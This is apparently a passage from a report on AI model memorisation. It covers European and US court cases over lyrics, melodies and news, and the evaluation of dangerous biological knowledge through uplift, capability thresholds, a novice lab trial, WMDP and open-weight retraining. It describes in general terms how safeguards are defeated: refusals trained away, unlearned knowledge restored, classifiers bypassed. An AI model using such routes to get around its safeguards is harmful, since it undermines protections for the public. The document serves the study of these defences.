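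### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

The first major European judgment to treat a language model's weights as copies was about song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over songs by nine well-known German authors. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim when asked simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models store no specific training data and only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

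On 11 November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It reasoned that the lyrics in the outputs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were too long and complex to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. The court declined to decide how memorisation works in detail, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model" whether one calls this storing data or reflecting patterns. It also found it irrelevant that the model represents the lyrics as probabilities, because under the case law of the Court of Justice a reproduction exists even if people need technical aids to perceive the work.

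OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, such as finding patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. The court accepted that a developer may extract grammar, common terms and relationships between meanings from a text and turn them into parameters. But memorising a whole lyric goes beyond analysing it, so the exception did not apply.

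Under this reasoning, a developer could lawfully copy a lyric into its training dataset and still infringe because the model memorised it. To correct this, the developer would have to erase the memorised wording but could keep whatever the model had learned from the lyric about rhyme or German grammar. On this point the copyright standard requires less than removal, because a model retrained without the lyric would have neither.

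The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose information about its use of them, and to pay damages. It rejected only a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. OpenAI has appealed. If the appeal overturns only the part of the order about the model weights, the part about outputs could still stand, and OpenAI could comply with it by using a filter.

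### Melodies in Suno

The same court extended its approach to music on 31 July 2026. GEMA's second case concerned six compositions, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA claimed rights only in the music, not in the lyrics or the recordings.

GEMA's employees and lawyers had typed each song's original lyrics, title and musical style into Suno, without describing the melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered each song's prompt repeatedly, four times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos". Suno generated two recordings each time, and they submitted the ones that showed the copying most clearly. GEMA argued that the lyrics had influenced only which syllables the melody stressed, so any matching melody must have come from the model.

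The order bars Suno, unless GEMA consents, from copying these works in the United States to train a music model, storing them in Germany in a model's parameters, offering them to the German public through such a model or an application that uses it, or reproducing or publishing altered versions in outputs. Each breach can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros or up to six months' imprisonment. Suno must also pay damages and disclose how it used four of the six works and what it earned from them. GEMA can enforce most of the order before it becomes final, provided it posts security to cover Suno's losses if the judgment is overturned.

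German law applied to the weights because Suno's service kept the model on servers in Germany. Moving those servers abroad would not be enough to comply, because the order also covers offering the works to people in Germany through an application that uses the model. The order refers to versions 3.5 and 4 and does not require Suno to destroy or retrain the model. Suno could license the works, withdraw the affected versions from Germany or try to remove the melodies from the weights. If it tried to remove the melodies, it would bear the risk that another of GEMA's prompts could still reproduce one of them.

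The court compared the model's weights to JPEG images and MP3 files, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). These formats discard some of the original data, but the resulting files still count as copies. The court also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected the fair use defence, according to Conventus Law. That conclusion would not bind a US court.

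### Weights that never held a copy

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London refused to treat a model as an infringing copy. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claims about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claims about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced those outputs. The blocking gave Getty what it could have expected from a court order on the outputs, without any change to the model's weights.

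Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy", which UK law forbids importing or distributing in certain circumstances. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a copy can exist in electronic storage, including in the cloud. But she held that something cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. The experts had told the court that the training dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, so the dataset was about 64,000 times larger.

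That ratio proves that the weights could not hold all the pictures, but they could still hold a few, most likely ones that occur many times in the training data. The judge accepted that memorisation can happen, for example with watermarks, but found no evidence that the model had memorised any of the works in the case. Taylor Wessing therefore thinks that the London and Munich judgments differ mainly because of the evidence, while The Freelance describes the Suno judgment as a direct contradiction of *Getty*. Taylor Wessing's reading seems better, since GEMA could produce the lyrics from the model and Getty did not allege that the weights had memorised its pictures.

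*Getty* also provides some support for unlearning as a remedy. The judge relied on *Sony v Ball*, an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the copied data. By analogy, a model that had once memorised a song would stop being an infringing copy when it no longer contained the song. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to take the question of infringing copies to the Court of Appeal.

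Critics of the German approach object to its central comparison, between a language model and an MP3 file. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that language models store statistical relationships, and that calling these copies erases the distinction between a work and the auxiliary material around it. An MP3 file also consists of numbers that look nothing like a song, but a person makes it to reproduce one recording, and it does so every time. A language model may reproduce a lyric for one prompt but not another, or in only some of its answers to the same prompt. The analogy works well for text that the model reproduces almost every time, and gets weaker as extraction takes more attempts. Neither Munich order sets a number of attempts at which a work ceases to be reproducible.

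### The dolphins at Lake Balaton

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice concerns a chatbot that fetches articles from the web. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini's use of its news articles. The publisher relies on a right related to but separate from copyright, which EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. Its main example is an article about the singer Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described the size of the planned pool and critics' objections, although the article contained neither.

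Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. He argues that the publisher's right covers an article's form of expression and not the facts it reports, because the EU did not intend to give publishers a monopoly on news. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release summarising the opinion, sets out two ways in which a chatbot can infringe. It may obtain an article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

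The second way covers some paraphrases. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful, but Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets the test. A chatbot may therefore repeat the news in an article, and a developer that blocked every answer about the article's subject would do more than this right requires. The test considers whether the answer replaces the article for its reader, so it differs from a search for identical words.

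Removing the article from the weights would not help Like Company, since Gemini can fetch it whenever someone asks. The provider would have to stop fetching it or control how closely answers follow it. In Szpunar's view, a provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. On this approach, a good filter would reduce the number of infringing answers and also help the provider avoid liability for those that remain.

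The Hungarian court had also asked about training. Szpunar regards those questions as hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he discusses them anyway. He thinks the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he would not extend it to obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or to works whose owners have opted out in machine-readable form, for instance through a robots.txt file, which tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. Such an opt-out does not remove anything from a model that has already trained on the page.

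This hypothetical part also considers the trained model itself, on which the courts in Munich and London disagree. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, warns that his views on such matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The Court can decide the dispute without ruling on these matters, so the appeal in the OpenAI case may answer the question more directly.

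The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges have begun deliberating, and the case was still awaiting judgment on 16 November, when Schrepel (2026) discussed it in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*.

### Fair use and stored copies in the United States

In the United States, a developer can admit that it copied a work and still win an infringement case, because fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Showing that a model's weights contain a copy would therefore not be enough to decide the case.

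The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. The US Copyright Office advises Congress, but its views do not bind the courts. In May 2025 it applied this definition to model weights in a pre-publication version of the third part of its report on AI. In the Office's view, whether the weights count as a copy of a work depends on whether the model has retained or memorised substantial protected expression from it. If it has, someone who copies the weights could infringe even if they had no part in the training. The Office also thought that effective limits on a model's ability to output protected material could support a claim of fair use.

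Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to adopt a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this test unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the relevant cases, though he had no clients in the field when the article appeared. Lyrics that ChatGPT recited in reply to simple questions would probably meet the test. The outcome for Suno is less clear, because GEMA supplied the full lyrics and in one instance repeated its prompt 176 times.

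Courts in the leading lawsuits have said little about whether weights are copies. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use, even if the models had memorised them as the authors alleged. He noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them, and that the authors did not claim any had. The case would have been different if it had. The filter was therefore important to the ruling, and the later extraction of two whole novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that a future case could depend heavily on evidence about it.

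Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve them as evidence, but it does not have to destroy or retrain its models. The settlement covers past conduct, and the authors can still sue over infringing outputs.

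Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v Meta*. Meta had further trained its Llama models not to repeat certain text. Even with prompts designed to defeat this training, an expert in the case could not get any model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. Chhabria used this evidence to assess harm to the market for the books and did not consider whether the weights were copies. The authors lost largely because they had too little evidence of such harm, so the judgment does not establish that training on books is always lawful.

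In *Concord v Anthropic*, music publishers complained that Claude reproduced their lyrics, sometimes when users hadn't asked for them. They said that when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, Claude borrowed from Don McLean's "American Pie". In January 2025 the parties resolved part of the dispute, with Anthropic agreeing to keep its existing guardrails, apply them to new models, and investigate failures the publishers reported. In March 2025 the judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction against using the lyrics in training. At that point, the publishers had obtained measures to suppress the lyrics in Claude's output, but no changes to the model's weights.

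The New York Times went much further in its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, which requests the destruction of all models and training sets that incorporate its articles. Judge Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in April 2025. The Times might be able to obtain destruction without proving that the weights are copies, because the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and also of moulds, master recordings and other things that could be used to reproduce them. A lawyer could argue that this includes a model that can output a newspaper article. But the remedy is discretionary, and a judge might hesitate to destroy a model with many lawful uses if a filter or unlearning could prevent the infringement.

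### Why leaving a work out does not prove independent creation

Copyright law allows someone to create a work identical to an existing one, provided they didn't copy it. Judge Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", and by some magic composed it, would be its author. A developer who retrains a model on a dataset without a song's files might hope to argue that any remaining resemblance to the song is independent creation.

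To make that argument, the developer must show that the model had no access to the song, and deleting the official copies is not enough. The words may survive in reviews, parodies, translations and newspaper reports, as Jha and colleagues' search for one lyric illustrates. Someone who copies from a quotation is still copying the original. Characters can also return through other people's pictures or fan fiction, as Mickey Mouse did in CommonCanvas. If the developer trained the new model on text from an older one, that text may include a lyric the older model had memorised.

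A developer could still be liable even if it did not know about these sources. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" with "My Sweet Lord", even though he had copied it subconsciously. Courts can infer copying when a defendant had access to a work and produced something similar. If the match is close and long enough, it can itself be evidence of access.

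The length of a match matters because long matches rarely happen by chance. Even if a model that had not been trained on a lyric had a one in five chance of guessing each next word, which is generous, its chance of getting twenty words in a row would be about one in 95 trillion. If a retrained model recites a whole verse, the most likely explanation is that its developer missed a copy of the lyric when removing it from the training data. A match of three or four ordinary words is much weaker evidence, and a record of the training data might help the developer show that it was a coincidence.

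The song can also enter after training, through a user's prompt or a web search, and the model's training history doesn't show where those words came from. Near access-freeness, a mathematical guarantee that compares the model with one trained without the work, similarly requires someone to first identify which training data contain the work.

Retraining without the song still removes the most direct source of the copying and may reduce the number of infringing answers. But the developer would need to test the new model in the same way as one that had gone through unlearning.

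### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet this duty. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The copyright chapter commits signatories to keeping a copyright policy, collecting only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web, and respecting machine-readable opt-outs. Their crawlers must not circumvent paywalls or other technical protection, and must avoid sites that courts or public authorities in the EU have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. Signatories must also name a contact for rightsholders and handle well-founded complaints within a reasonable time.

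The code calls for appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent a model's outputs from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about such uses in the documentation. These duties apply whether a signatory uses the model in its own product or supplies it to others.

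The chapter does not require companies to remove a work from a model's weights, and it sets no limit on memorisation. A publisher's complaint might lead a company to add a filter, but the code does not commit it to retraining or unlearning. Signing the code also does not prove that a company complies with copyright law. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company could honour every commitment in the chapter and still infringe copyright by keeping a lyric in its model.

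### What counts as success in each place

The music publisher can ask for proof, similar to an ordinary deletion record, that the song has been removed from the dataset. The developer should list the files it found and search the remaining data, including backups and processed versions, for long stretches of the lyric. In the EU, even a developer that copied the song lawfully for text and data mining may keep the copy only as long as the mining requires. Deletion does not cancel liability for earlier copying, and it does not always remove the grounds for an injunction. German courts generally presume that an infringer may infringe again until it signs an undertaking to stop, with a penalty for breaking it.

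Removing a work from a model's weights succeeds when people can no longer extract the protected expression, but the standard of proof varies by jurisdiction. In Munich, the developer would need evidence that the lyric was no longer reproducibly contained in the model. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper predict for the United States, showing that extraction had become difficult might be enough. Neither standard requires the model to match one retrained without the song, and a correct answer about the song's subject would not count against the developer. A filter may support a fair use defence in the US, but it does not change whether the weights contain a copy. Whether they do matters most for open-weight models, because each download of a model that contains the lyric could be another copy.

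In the output, removal succeeds if no answer takes too much of the song's protected expression, whether the user asked for the lyric or for a new song on the same theme. A filter can achieve this while letting through facts, discussion and lawful quotation. Courts have not set an acceptable failure rate, but Szpunar's opinion suggests they may consider whether recognisable expression appears systematically and whether the provider took effective measures against it. For a closed model, a well-maintained filter could give the publisher most of what it wants, even without proof that the song has been removed from the weights.

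## The safety standard: when dangerous knowledge is sufficiently reduced

The safety evaluator wants know-how about dangerous pathogens removed from a language model because of what a malicious person could do with the model's help. The woman can invoke Article 17 and the music publisher can sue, but the evaluator has no personal right to enforce because nobody owns this knowledge. There is also no single document whose deletion would be enough. Developers and regulators therefore treat the demand as a question of risk, and the demand is met when the remaining risk is judged acceptable. Developers can lower that risk by removing knowledge from the weights, filtering answers, checking who their users are and protecting the weights from theft.

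### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model. If someone would succeed at a harmful task with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, evaluators can report the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀. The ratio alone doesn't show how many more people would succeed. It is 2 whether the probability rises from one in a million to two in a million or from one in ten to two in ten, but the first rise adds one success per million people who try and the second adds one per ten. The danger to the public also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does.

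Every measurement of uplift needs a baseline, and developers choose different ones. For novices, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its most serious biological threshold. A fixed date matters because, if each new model were compared only with last year's, each could appear to add little while the total help available kept growing.

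Uplift also depends on both the model and the user. Bogen and colleagues describe a person who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source and asks a model to explain the parts they do not understand. One harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction might complete what this person knows. The same answer would give no uplift to a chemist who already knows it or to a beginner who cannot use it.

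### Capability thresholds

AI companies judge risk using capability thresholds. A threshold describes something a model could help people do, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, which are its published reports on testing new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the world's few hundred relevant specialists.

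For a model at CB-1, Anthropic commits to classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), controlled exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for ways around the safeguards, and security for the weights. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. The policy separately recommends that every developer in the industry make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, whether people use it through a product or steal the weights. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to following these industry-wide recommendations, although earlier versions presented some of them as its own commitments.

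OpenAI sorts chemical and biological capabilities into three tiers. At Tier 1, a model offers little beyond public sources, or minor help to experts. At Tier 2, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. At Tier 3, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human intervention. OpenAI's older and broader *Preparedness Framework* has High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development.

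None of these descriptions contains a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, that would be the difference between enabling one of them and enabling all 10,000. One might be too many if the weapon could kill thousands, so a threshold defined by the typical novice could miss the risk that matters most.

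OpenAI first runs automated tests, which can help show that a model is below a threshold, though a high score doesn't prove the model has reached it. The company therefore also considers experts' attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests before making what it calls a holistic judgement. It treats the best performance its testers can obtain as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better prompts or tools. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may apply the safeguards anyway, as it did for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It has since said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model.

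The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing a model that reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

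All three companies commit to managing risk, but none commits to removing knowledge from a model's weights. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive ones. Any dangerous knowledge in the model's weights is therefore present in both.

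### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and the safety and security chapter of the code of practice explains how signatories can do this. They must define measurable risk tiers, leave a safety margin for error, and go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must always consider the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's examples of suitable safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting access. Signatories can choose among these, so they don't have to remove dangerous knowledge from a model if other safeguards make its risks acceptable.

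California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes information that a model outputs if people can find substantially similar information somewhere other than another such model. California's definition therefore also has a baseline, but it concerns whether the information is available elsewhere, not how much easier a model makes it to use.

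SB 53 holds developers to the safety frameworks they publish but does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer might comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to replace the prohibition with duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

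Neither state requires developers to remove dangerous knowledge, such as pathogen know-how, from a model. A developer's own published framework has more practical force, because California can penalise a large developer for not following it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU code, and it defines biological risk almost exactly as the code does.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

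The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. Most such studies have asked participants to write plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. But people who write better plans may still be unable to carry them out, because laboratory work depends heavily on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

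Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, working alone on five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols or training in the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

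The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five people without them (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

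Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success.

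After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the people with language models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But they struggled to assemble DNA, a task for which the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

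The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn typical novices into competent virologists within two months. It is weaker evidence about the worst case. Participants could not get help from other people or work outside the sessions, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might use the models better. The models are also now well over a year old, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks of the trial. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

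### Where the latest models stand

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, and its difficult decisions are about CB-2. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

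A model can give well-resourced attackers significant uplift and remain below CB-2, because a model reaches that threshold only if it can replace rare experts. According to Anthropic's policy changelog, a threshold introduced in March 2025 covered models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes. The changelog also shows that Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, shortly before the Mythos 5 decision. Anthropic said it did this to track the threat more closely. Mythos 5 might have crossed a threshold worded like the one from 2025.

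Anthropic asked participants to use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

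These figures are people's estimates of what they could have done without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably had not crossed CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in capability before release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much the earlier decision relied on evaluations with human participants. These evaluations take too long to repeat each time a researcher adjusts an unlearning method, so research on removal relies on a much quicker test.

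### The WMDP benchmark

In 2024, Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because more than half concern cybersecurity, an average over the whole set is a poor measure of knowledge about weapons in the usual sense, and researchers generally report each subject separately. The questions are a proxy because publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues instead asked about neighbouring or preliminary facts and left out the most sensitive material, assuming that a model that lacks the neighbouring facts will also lack the dangerous ones.

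Each question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of the subject should get about 25 per cent right. Chance can move the score by about 2.4 percentage points either way on the biology questions, and by about 4.2 on the smaller chemistry set. A biology score of 26 per cent after unlearning is therefore consistent with guessing. A score of 10 per cent would suggest that the knowledge remains, because a model has to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

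A high WMDP score is weak evidence of uplift. GPT-4, released in 2023, already answered about 82 per cent of the biology questions correctly, but the more capable models in Hong and colleagues' trial did not measurably increase the number of novices who completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The multiple-choice format also inflates scores. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that models could answer nearly a third of WMDP's biology questions using shortcuts, such as picking the longest option.

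A low WMDP score can mean different things depending on how it came about. A model that has never learned the basic facts of a field probably can't help much with that field from memory, so WMDP can be a useful first screen. But unlearning methods often use the benchmark as their target, and a developer can lower the score without removing any knowledge. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) built a filter for the open-weight model Qwen3-14B that refused 96 per cent of WMDP's biology questions without changing any of the model's weights. They measured success by the refusal rate, which is reasonable for suppression but does not measure what the weights still contain.

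The benchmark also omits much of what a person would want from a model. It does not test long conversations, photographs of failed experiments, or whether the model can reason from a missing fact once the user supplies it. Bogen and colleagues note that evaluations of unlearning often leave out that last case. The gap is wider for cybersecurity because a model can now carry out parts of an attack itself, which testers can measure directly by giving it a simulated system to break into. A WMDP score is best understood as a measure of textbook knowledge close to a dangerous subject. It can support a claim about uplift only alongside evidence about what people can do with the model.

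### Where to draw the line

Even with a perfect measure of uplift, a developer would still have to decide which knowledge to remove, because most of the relevant knowledge, like school chemistry, also has ordinary uses. People can use the techniques for growing a virus to develop vaccines or weapons, and a model that suggests molecules for new drugs lets people with less expertise find useful compounds, some of which could be toxic. If the developer removes only step-by-step instructions for weapons, a capable model may reconstruct them from the science that remains. Removing the science too would make the model much less useful to doctors, students and researchers, who vastly outnumber attackers.

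Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the line between beneficial and harmful uses is hard to draw and skilled attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. In August 2026 it cut these blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The remaining blocks still prevent legitimate virologists from using the public model for this work.

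Anthropic could change its restrictions within months because they were in the safeguards rather than the weights. If it had removed biology from the weights, it would have had to retrain the model to restore it, and it could not have offered the same model with fewer restrictions to a verified vaccine laboratory. For a closed model, this flexibility is a strong argument for suppression. But the model still has the dangerous capability, so safety depends on users not bypassing the classifiers and on nobody stealing the weights. A developer can reduce that dependence by leaving some knowledge out of training. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness on biological and cyber threats partly to Anthropic's avoiding relevant training.

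### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model has to meet a much higher standard, because it gives up control of almost every safeguard that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on. If safety depends on the model lacking certain knowledge, the model must still lack that knowledge after strangers have tried to restore it. They can train the model on biology papers, for example, or train away its refusals. Bogen and colleagues also cite research in which a model regained unlearned knowledge about biological hazards after further training on unrelated, harmless text.

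An evaluator therefore has to retrain the model as an attacker would and then measure the uplift, rather than only testing the model as released. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology, gave it web browsing, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. The result supported the release by showing how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, so OpenAI did not have to claim that the model had forgotten anything. It applied only to the training methods and tools that OpenAI tried, and attackers can use better ones as they appear.

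The EU code takes account of this difference by requiring signatories to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they distribute the model. It specifically mentions attacks that retrain the model.

Developers of open-weight models sometimes argue that a new release adds little risk because similar models are already available. Its uplift over those models may be small, but if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, many small increases can add up without any release exceeding the limit. A fixed baseline counts these increases together. Compared with the tools of 2021, the same model might provide substantial uplift, and the developer would need evidence that dangerous capabilities are absent from the weights and hard to restore.

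## Measuring leakage of exact wording and of underlying knowledge

A language model can leak a phone number, a song lyric or know-how about pathogens, but no single test detects all three. Verbatim leakage is output that repeats the targeted wording exactly or almost exactly, which a program can detect by comparing texts. Conceptual leakage conveys the same facts, plot or know-how in other words, so a person or another model has to assess the meaning. Other tests check for statistical traces of training, which can exist even if the model never outputs anything recognisable.

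### The probability of extracting a passage

The usual test for exact wording is called discoverable extraction. A tester takes 100 tokens from the training data, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (about 38 English words). Most such tests use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. The model therefore always gives the same continuation, and each passage either passes or fails.

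Chatbots usually choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage on which the greedy test goes wrong at the 37th token, because the correct token is only the second most probable. The greedy test would count this passage as safe, but with random sampling the same model produces the whole continuation in about 16 per cent of attempts.

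Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the whole continuation. If p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second once the first is in place, and so on, then

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

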